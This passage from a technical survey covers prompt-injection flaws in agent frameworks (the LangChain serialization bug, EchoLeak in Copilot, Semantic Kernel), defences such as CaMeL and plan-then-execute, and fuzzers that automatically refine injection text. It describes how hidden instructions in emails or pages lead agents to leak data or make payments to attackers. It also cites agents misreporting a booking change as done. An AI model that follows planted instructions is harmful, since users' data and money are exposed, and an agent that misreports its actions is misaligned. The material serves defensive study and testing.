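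In December 2025, LangChain disclosed that its saving functions did not escape ordinary data containing the same marker, so loading that data turned it into a genuine LangChain object. GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), a copy of the advisory, explains how prompt injection could exploit this. A model's response has fields besides its answer, and planted text can influence them. Features such as event streaming and message history saved those fields and loaded them again, so an application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only files it had written itself.

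A forged object could request a secret, such as the key to a paid service, from the application's environment variables, and the loading function supplied it by default. The function had a list of approved classes, or types of object, but Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, discovered that creating an object of one approved class immediately contacts a server. The attacker could choose that server and receive the secret without seeing the agent's replies. An allowlist is safe only if every item on it is safe when an attacker chooses the values passed to it.

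Cyata did not find a way to run code through loading alone, but code could run if the application later used a malicious template. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3.

LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The saving functions now escape the marker, which works here because the saved format has a fixed grammar. The loading functions now accept fewer classes and no longer supply secrets by default.

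The flaw had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, perhaps because reviewers look for danger where a program loads data rather than where it saves it. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, and other companies have the same problem. In *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*, Callahan (2026) reports that Check Point researchers disclosed 11 flaws in six agent frameworks in August 2026, including more cases of unsafe loading.

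### Answers that carry data out

Displaying an answer can leak data even if none of it runs as code. A web address can contain data as well as the name of a site. If an application automatically loads an image from an address in the model's answer, the request sends that data to whoever runs the site.

PT Security's *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes how EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker use links in this way. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions and gathers data from the company's files and chats. It puts the data into links in its output, and the data reaches the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

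The attack also got around a content security policy, a browser rule that limits where a page can load content from. Such a rule can fail if an approved site forwards requests to other sites.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and a publication date of 11 June. Microsoft had already fixed it in May, according to PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to a news report reposted as RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there was no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

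Microsoft put EchoLeak in the same class of flaw as the one in LLMMathChain (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*; INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374*, 2023). In both, a program passes output to another component without neutralising the parts that have a special meaning for that component, such as Python code for an interpreter or a link for the software that displays it.

Removing every link would prevent this kind of leak, but users often want to see an agent's sources. It is better for the model to cite each document by number and for the program to insert the address it recorded when it fetched the document. The model then cannot add private data to the address. The same restriction should apply to any reasoning the application displays.

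### A check for each destination

Model output needs a separate check for each program that runs or displays it, because no single cleaning step makes text safe everywhere. For example, escaping a quotation mark for a web page does not make a Python program safe to run.

| Destination | Check | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Strict schema and allowed values | Missing, extra or malformed arguments | A valid call that serves the attacker |
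| Code interpreter | Sandbox | Access to the host's files and passwords | False results and damage inside the sandbox |
| Database | Parameterised query | A value that turns into a command | A valid query for another customer's records |
| Displayed text | Escaping and limits on links and images | Scripts and requests to unknown sites | False statements |
| Storage | Data-only format | Data that turns into an object | False data that the agent trusts later |

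A schema defines which fields a call must have, and the type and allowed values of each. If an order's status can only be "open" or "closed", the program should reject everything else, including longer text that contains one of those words.

Parameterised queries help only when the developer writes the query and the model supplies the values. If the model writes the whole query, including the command, there may be no separate value to protect. In that case, the database account should have read-only access, limited to the records the user is allowed to see.

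A data-only format can hold text, numbers and lists but cannot make a program create an object. JSON, a common text format, is safe in this sense unless the program reading it gives some entries a special meaning, as LangChain did with its marker.

The program should run each check on the final version of the text, after any decoding or rewriting. Otherwise it may send the destination text that it never checked.

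### Valid calls that nobody authorised

Microsoft's researchers found a second flaw in Semantic Kernel. The library let agents run code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. The flaw did not involve malformed output; a developer had accidentally included a helper function among the tools that the model could call. The function copied files from the container to the computer running the agent, and the model could choose where to save them.

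An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent write a malicious script in the container and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time someone signed in. The call to copy the file was well formed and the file path was valid, but the model should never have had access to the function that copied it. Microsoft removed that function from the model's tools in version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition. It also restricted which folders the function could write to when a developer's own code called it.

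The tool cannot be removed if the agent needs it for its job. Suppose a company asks a bookkeeping agent to pay a printing company's invoice for €1,840. A forged email in the inbox claims that the printing company has changed banks, so the agent writes a payment call with the attacker's account number. The call has all the fields, a positive amount and an allowed currency. European account numbers also contain two check digits, which let a program detect typing errors by checking that the rearranged number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The attacker's account number passes this test too because the account is real.

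A program can check a call's syntax from the call alone, but to decide whether to make the payment, it also needs information about who is asking and what the payment is for. It should confirm that the user may spend this amount from the company's account, that an unpaid invoice matches the call, and that the money is going to the account in the supplier's record. The last check would stop this payment. It is safer still if the agent supplies only the invoice number and the tool looks up the rest, as with the bookshop's refund tool.

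The attacker might then try to make the agent change the supplier's record instead. Changes to bank details therefore need a separate permission, and a person should confirm them by calling a phone number the company already has on file. The approval screen should show the old account number directly from the record and the new one directly from the proposed change, because the agent's summary could repeat false claims from the forged email.

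## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A ReAct agent chooses each call after reading what the last tool returned, so a program that checks its calls has to catch each bad one as the agent makes it. Under the plan-then-execute strategy, the agent instead chooses all its calls from the user's request before it reads any tool result, and the program runs only those calls. A forged email can still change the data in a call but cannot add a call.

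### A design meant to save tokens

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this design, intended to avoid sending an agent's growing context back to the model at every step, not to improve security. A planner writes every step at once, using placeholders such as #E1 for results that do not exist yet. A worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. A solver then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

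With GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct across six sets of questions and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, ReWOO used an average of 1,986 tokens, compared with 9,795 for ReAct.

The same design prevents planted text from adding a tool call, because the planner has finished before the agent reads that text. The text can still reach the solver and corrupt the answer, or pass through a placeholder into a later search.

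### One email task in two designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward private emails to an outside address.

| Stage | ReAct | Plan-then-execute |
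|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The model writes one call, to read the calendar | The model writes the whole plan: read the calendar, then email John Doe |
| The calendar comes back | The model reads the hidden text and then chooses its next call | The model reads the hidden text while it writes the body of the email |
| The hidden text works | The agent searches the inbox and emails the stranger | John Doe receives a false schedule |

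The fixed plan protects the user only if the program follows it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends treating the plan as unchangeable once execution starts. An attacker who can edit the stored plan, as in Wang's tests, bypasses the whole design.

Some programs also let the model make tool calls of its own while it carries out a step. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof checker to study such agents. The study compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys planted text. Let V(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the user's private data is s and the attacker's text is a. The agent is secure if, for every pair s and s′,

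V(s, a) ≠ V(s′, a) for some a  ⟹  Vref(s, b) ≠ Vref(s′, b) for some b

Planted text must not let the attacker learn anything that the task itself would not have revealed. If an assistant sends the user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting, planted text that asks for those times gains the attacker nothing, but planted text that extracts a password-reset code gives the attacker information the task would have kept private.

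Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, by the first untrusted read, the program has permanently withdrawn every tool that planted text could make the agent call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call. If the program withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read an untrusted email and then a secret, the planted text can make the agent send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. The rule also stops the agent from sending a legitimate reply to an email it has read. A user can approve such a reply, but the approval should cover the exact message. If it covers any one email, the attacker's call can use it before the legitimate reply is sent.

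### Patterns that restrict the agent

Plan-then-execute is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through tool results |
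| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its calls before it reads any results | Change the data in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
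| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply through tool results |

A fixed plan offers little protection if the tools it uses are too flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that plans in advance to search for files and move them. Planted text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

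### How CaMeL runs a task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines code-then-execute with the dual-LLM pattern and also records where each value came from. Suppose the user wants to send today's schedule to the person chairing the afternoon meeting, whose address is in the invitation.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program. It never sees the calendar.
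2. An interpreter runs the program, reads the calendar and stores the result in a variable.
3. The program passes the invitation to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for the address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an invitation and the schedule from the user's private calendar. Any value that the program computes from them inherits these records.
5. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter applies the security policies. A policy might allow private data to go only to people who may already read it.

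If an attacker has put a different address in the invitation, the plan still runs, but the policy should block the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the policies guard against.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules for combining such records. A value that depends on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

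The privileged model has to write code that handles tool results without seeing them, so it needs a description of their format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that developers had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

### The cost in completed tasks

Several groups have published results for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared the original paper's GPT-4o figures with their own run of an undefended agent, so the gap between the two is approximate. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on all 97 harmless tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies.

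| Test | Set-up | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | No defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

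CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task. But in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, it completed more of the users' tasks than the undefended agent during attacks, 54.5% compared with 50.0%.

The policies caused much of the lost usefulness but stopped few of the attacks in this benchmark. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack required a call that the user's task would never need, so the fixed plan alone should block them. *SPA* (2026) found a similar pattern in another agent that plans first. Turning on the agent's data-flow rules reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, but also reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%.

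Leaving the policies off may be riskier than these figures indicate, because most AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent do something new, which a fixed plan already prevents. Against planted facts, as in the agent data injection tests, only strict tracking of data stopped every attack. CaMeL's policies take work to write because, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues note, they are specific to each domain.

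Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched CaMeL's score of zero successful attacks with a simpler defence, in which a model removes suspicious text from tool results. The agent still completed 74.1% of harmless tasks. They warn, however, that the benchmark's attacks are weak. A stronger attack might get past the cleaning model, whereas no injected text can add a call to a plan that the program has already fixed.

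### What planted data can still change

The quarantined model can still return a wrong address or a false summary. Whether that does harm depends on the policies, and for some tasks no policy works well. Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2 with its data tracking always on. Its planner can declare in advance that a task may rely on certain outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to make the payment described in a file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. A rule against payments based on files would stop this attack, but also the legitimate payment. With a supplier record like the one in the bookkeeping example, the program could check the account number.

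A plan can also be so general that an attacker regains control. One banking task asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. The file's contents therefore determined the calls, even though the program never departed from its plan.

The tracking can have gaps. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of one. In their example, a variable keeps its old value only when a customer's balance is above a threshold. Its value therefore reveals something about the balance, but the interpreter treats it as public and lets an email depend on it. An outsider cannot write the program, so this leak can occur only if the plan already has the right structure. Randori runs on an interpreter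 whose data-tracking rules have machine-checked proofs that rule out this type of leak.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. One agent read the database, which contained planted text, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data separately and has the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool results. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the remedy.

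### Agents that operate a computer

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed plan to agents that use a mouse and keyboard, even though such agents normally look at the screen before each action. The planner writes branches in advance for the screens it might encounter. At each branch point, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check compares the description with what the plan expected, and the program takes the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

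With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design, called CaMeL-NOVA, kept 57% of the undefended agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task. It completed only 28% of the same tasks on the first attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already has a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught only some of the fake banners, and a second model struggled to distinguish them from real ones.

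Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that branch steering attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against a ReAct agent and in 65 of 74 against CaMeL-NOVA. The test set consists mainly of attacks that a fixed plan was never designed to stop, and CaMeL-NOVA has no data policies, so the result does not mean that planning is useless against ordinary injections.

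COBRA adds limits to each branch of the plan before the agent sees the screen. The same click could open a preview or submit a payment, so COBRA checks the network request that the click produces, including the site, the operation and values such as a delivery address. If a necessary value is missing, COBRA can ask the user for it before the plan starts. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full test set and kept 97% of its performance on harmless tasks.

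Writing the limits remains difficult. COBRA uses a model to write them, and 28 of the 30 sets that the researchers checked by hand were right. Of the other two, one blocked an operation that the user had authorised, and one allowed an operation that the user had not. COBRA also needs a description of what each website can do. On another benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused an approved site succeeded without these descriptions, and none succeeded with them. COBRA cannot enforce a limit on a price that appears on the screen but not in the network request.

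The loss in usefulness is still considerable. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as a ReAct agent and 38.8% when it played both of COBRA's roles.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks overstate how well fixed plans work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. The researchers wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, and included helpful instructions in the outside text. On a real shopping site, for example, the checkout page may include an instruction to log in first. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks.

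Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about everyday assistants. They think that outside text should rarely decide which steps an email and calendar assistant takes, and that a flexible plan can handle details such as an unknown number of recipients. Both views are plausible, but for different jobs. Sending a schedule is easy to plan in advance, but fixing a software fault usually isn't, because the next step depends on the error message.

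Better planners should reduce the loss of usefulness where a plan is possible. On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures leave out a large part of the loss.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, object to the way researchers usually measure that cost. When a policy blocks a call, the test counts the task as a failure, although in practice the agent could ask the user. The undefended agent makes the same call without asking, which amounts to unlimited approval. They propose reporting

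TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human approvals / all tasks

Evaluations usually compare the defended agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞. Many products already require confirmation before risky actions, so a defence that can identify safe calls may reduce interruptions.

Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES, a system that tracks data. A FIDES agent plans one step at a time and may read outside text when it needs to, but the program then treats the agent's later decisions as untrusted. Prudentia also takes the policies into account, so it can avoid reading such text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

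Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each call. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. If the email contains a hidden eleventh job, that approval covers it too, so the program should show the user the full text the model will read, including anything the email software normally hides. The researchers counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed the user would always agree.

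## Fuzzing agents for injection flaws

A fixed plan or a data policy can fail on an input that its developer never tried. Dziemian and colleagues relied on hundreds of people to find such inputs, whereas fuzzing automates the search. A fuzzer generates inputs, runs the software on each one and builds new inputs from those that got furthest. The method has a long record on ordinary software. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

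### The parts of a fuzzer

A fuzzer starts with a few inputs, such as valid image files. It mutates them, perhaps by changing some bytes, and runs the program on the results. To detect whether an input made the program do something new, it usually tracks branch coverage, a record of which paths through the code have run. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach a new branch, and a selection rule determines which of them to mutate next. An oracle is the check for whether a run failed. Most fuzzers still use crashes for this, as *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

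Each of these parts has to change for an agent. The executor runs much the same code whether the model asks to read a file or overwrite it, so branch coverage reveals little. Random byte changes turn a sentence into nonsense that the model ignores. An agent can email private files to a stranger without crashing, so the fuzzer needs another way to detect failures.

| Part | Ordinary program | Agent |
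|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | Valid files or messages | Templates based on known injections |
| Mutation | Changes to bytes or fields | A language model rewrites the planted text |
| Feedback | New branches in the code | Success on new tasks, or new sequences of tool calls |
| Selection | Inputs that reached new code | Text that succeeded or changed what the agent did |
| Oracle | A crash | A check for a forbidden action or an altered record |

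### The same input can give different results

An image viewer normally does the same thing each time it opens a given file, but a model samples its output, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time with one try and 80% with 25, across five malicious tasks.

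If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly work. The lower figure suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some cases and succeeded easily in others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. An average also gives sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as running a malicious program.

Random variation between runs can also mislead the fuzzer. Suppose 100 mutated texts each have a 3% chance of working. Running each one once would produce about three successes, even though those texts are no better than the rest. The fuzzer should therefore rerun a promising text before mutating it further. The final success rate should also come from fresh runs, because the fuzzer selected the text for doing well in the earlier ones.

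### Searching with only success or failure

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box fuzzer, which observes the agent only from outside. The fuzzer plants text in data that the agent will read, then checks whether the attack worked, for example by looking in the recipient's inbox. A near miss gives the same result as any other failure, so much of the design is meant to get more information from these yes-or-no results.

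The fuzzer starts with attack templates from earlier research, websites and the researchers' own ideas. A small model mutates them by shortening, expanding or rephrasing a template, writing a similar one, or combining two. The fuzzer tries each new template on a sample of tasks and scores it by the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for tasks on which every earlier template had failed. The bonus helps preserve templates that rarely succeed but do so on tasks where others fail.

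To select the next template, the fuzzer arranges them all in a tree, with each one below the template it came from. It then applies a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the template s with the highest value of

score(s) + c × √(ln N / n(s))

where N is the total number of visits, n(s) is the number of visits to s, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for templates that the search has rarely visited, so a few early successes don't absorb the whole budget.

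Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with o3-mini and on the VisualWebArena attack tasks with GPT-4o. They used each benchmark's handwritten attacks as the baseline.

| Tasks | Benchmark's attacks | Starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VisualWebArena | 36% | 54% | 70% |

More than half of each improvement came from the starting templates, before any mutation. When the fuzzer started from AgentDojo's own attacks instead, it stopped improving after about four of the ten rounds. Some of the gain may also come from trying more texts on each task. In the transfer tests, for instance, a task counted as a success if any of the five best templates worked.

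Those tests used tasks the fuzzer had not seen. The templates worked well on the same model but less reliably on other models.

| Model on unseen tasks | AgentDojo, benchmark's attacks | AgentDojo, five best templates | Web tasks, benchmark's attacks | Web tasks, five best templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
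| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | – | – | 50% | 67% |

On Claude, the fuzzed templates succeeded less often than the simpler attacks they were meant to replace. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of security if the attack text was tuned on another company's model. Tests of defences have the same problem. Repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the fuzzed attacks' success rate from 71% to 12%, below the 21% for AgentDojo's own attacks, but the fuzzer had tuned its text on an agent without that defence.

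### Recording the agent's tool calls

VeriGrey, the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues built, also records what the agent does during a test. A small wrapper around each tool logs its name and arguments before the tool runs. If a text leads to a new sequence of calls, the fuzzer keeps it. The fuzzer mutates a kept text once for a new tool, once for a new pair of consecutive calls and once for a new sequence. If the test goal is to send a file to an outside address, a text that makes the agent read the file but not send it has made progress toward the goal, but a black-box fuzzer would record only a failure.

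VeriGrey also fits each test to the user's task. The mutation model receives the task, the failed text and the calls that followed, then rewrites the text so that the attacker's goal looks like a necessary part of the task.

The main test ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Each search could run the agent up to 100 times and had 8.7 attacker goals on average. A goal counted as reached if the agent carried it out at least once.

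| Model | Goals reached, black-box fuzzer | Goals reached, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

These figures measure how many goals a tester can reach with that budget, and the chance that any single attack works could be far lower. They also do not show that VeriGrey beats AgentVigil. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with their own black-box fuzzer, which was inspired by AgentVigil but lacked its scoring and tree search. The same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so the small gain on Gemini could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger target.

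Fitting the text to the task contributed more than the feedback did. On GPT-4.1, the share of goals reached fell from 70.7% to 44.0% without the fitting and to 59.6% without the feedback. Feedback mattered most for goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which often take many steps. Without it, the share of hard goals reached fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

The choice of fuzzer can also change which defences look good. This comparison used 31 of the user tasks, again with GPT-4.1.

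| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Goals reached, black-box fuzzer | Goals reached, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| User's request repeated after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Markers around tool results | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Injection detector | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| List of allowed tools | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request stopped more than half of the black-box fuzzer's attacks, but VeriGrey succeeded almost as often against this defence as with no defence. A developer who tested only with the black-box fuzzer would therefore overestimate the protection. The list of allowed tools, which a model draws up from the user's request before the agent starts, held up against both fuzzers. Like a fixed plan, it limits what planted text can make the agent do, however persuasive the text is.

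Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with a security scanner that returned planted text. VeriGrey reached nine of ten goals and the black-box fuzzer reached six. With a list of allowed tools, VeriGrey reached five and the black-box fuzzer three, including one it had missed without the list. Restricting tools should not make an attack easier, so this was probably chance. The gaps between the fuzzers also deserve some caution, since they are only two or three goals in a single trial. The agent ran with every action approved in advance, so the test left out a protection that users normally have.

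The researchers took ten malicious add-ons from the public registry of OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant. Only one of the originals worked on each of three models. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using up to 20 runs per add-on, ten worked on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. In one case, the agent recognised an add-on's description as a likely attack but ran the attacker's command anyway. An attacker would still have to get the add-on onto the user's agent, which is harder than posting a web page.

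More capable models still need such tests. *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models and 41,824 recorded attack runs, and concluded that greater capability does not by itself make an agent robust.

### Testing a whole browser

A benchmark usually gives the agent simplified tools, whereas a browser assistant must handle scripts, hidden text and logged-in accounts. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer that runs inside a real browser. A model writes a test page, the fuzzer opens it in a new tab and the assistant processes it. The page contains a marker link that the user's task never requires, so the test has found a flaw if the assistant clicks it. The fuzzer uses the result when it prompts the model for the next page.

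The marker click is a good oracle because it is a definite event that ordinary code can detect. It produces few false alarms, but it misses cases where an assistant repeats a false claim in its summary without clicking anything.

Cohen's abstract reports that even the best AI browsers failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body of the paper calls these figures projected and illustrative. The demonstration used a simplified agent that Cohen built. The paper is useful as a design, but it provides no evidence about how often real products fail.

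*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence by testing agents on complete websites in a sandbox. Its program first monitors the agent doing the user's task and ranks the places on each page that an attacker could edit. It puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked place to find where that text appears in the model's context. It can then test each candidate text with a single model call, which takes much less compute than running the whole agent each time.

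If an attack fails in the full run, a judge model looks for the reason. The program rewrites the text if the agent read it and ignored it, or tries putting it in another place if the agent never read it.

Syros and colleagues ran the search five times for each of 11 combinations of task and attacker goal, using an agent called Browser Use with GPT-4o. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 searches and completed it in 18, so the failure rate is 78% if the oracle counts adoption and 33% if it counts only completion. One goal was to add a setting that would send news of a code repository to the attacker. The agent adopted this goal in four searches but never completed it, and the researchers attribute this to the long form it had to fill in. An agent that is better at forms might have succeeded, so a tester should record both rates.

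The judge can also query the website directly, for example to check whether a repository still exists, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of what happened. People manually confirmed 44 completed attacks across all the models and agents tested.

### Why tool-call coverage is not coverage of reasoning

The fuzzers record different things, so each has its own blind spots.

| Fuzzer | What it records | How it detects a failure | What it can miss |
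|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | Whether each attack worked | The benchmark's check for each goal | Attacks that nearly worked |
| VeriGrey | Tool calls and their arguments, in order | A check written for each goal | Different reasoning behind the same calls |
| Cohen's fuzzer | Clicks, page changes and network requests | A click on the marker link | False statements in the answer |
| *MUZZLE* | All text sent to and from the model | A judge model, sometimes with a check of the site | Failures that the judge misreads |

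A new sequence of tool calls shows that the agent did something new, but not why. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tries to change a booking. The tool reports success although nothing has changed. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the booking. In another, it looks up the booking first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The two runs can contain the same tool calls in the same order, but the first agent trusted a false report before it had any contrary evidence, while the second had the evidence and failed to use it.

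Such differences are common even when the test stays the same. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and evidence against that information also appeared. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. He and colleagues also found that automated analysis could detect that an agent had relied on the false information, but could not reliably identify where it first did so.

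A developer also has to decide how different a sequence must be to count as new. If the fuzzer compares only tool names, it treats a payment to the right supplier and a payment to a thief as the same. Comparing every argument exactly makes a one-word change in an email count as new behaviour, so the fuzzer may fill up with trivial variants. A reasonable compromise is to record broad categories, such as whether the recipient is known.

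*ToFu* (2026) fuzzes individual tools and notes that code coverage of a browser tool does not include the browser underneath it. Some bugs appear only after several valid calls in a particular order, and finding useful orders across many tools remains an open problem. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that span several tools and reports, for each one, the triggering prompt, the record of tool calls and evidence that an unsafe effect occurred. That is a good standard for any fuzzer, because an unusual sequence of calls may be harmless.

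### How much depends on luck

Fuzzers choose at random what to mutate and how. A random seed is a number that makes those choices repeatable, although the model's replies may still vary. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, tested how much the seed matters. They adapted Go-Explore, a search method that saves the states it reaches and returns to them to explore further, and used it to attack an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

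The experiment compared two ways of deciding whether a state was new. The simple version used only tool names, and the detailed one also used arguments, outputs and recent messages. Each search lasted 90 seconds. The table shows the number of alerts.

| Random seed | Tool names only | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
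| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Mean without seed 42 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The detailed version appears eight times as good on seed 42 alone, but the two versions have exactly the same mean when that seed is excluded.

By Bhatt and colleagues' standard, 70% to 90% of alerts were also false positives. They counted an attack as verified only if a tool result contained planted instructions, a dangerous call followed immediately and the call succeeded. This rule is strict enough to exclude coincidences, but it would also exclude an attack that took effect several steps later.

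Starting inputs seemed to matter as well. Prompts aimed at particular tools produced 13 alerts and one verified attack, compared with two alerts and no verified attacks for the basic search. Giving the search bonus points for suspicious behaviour produced 18 alerts, none of them verified. Combining both changes with the detailed version produced no alerts. But all of these runs used the same seed, 42, which is a reason to doubt the ranking.

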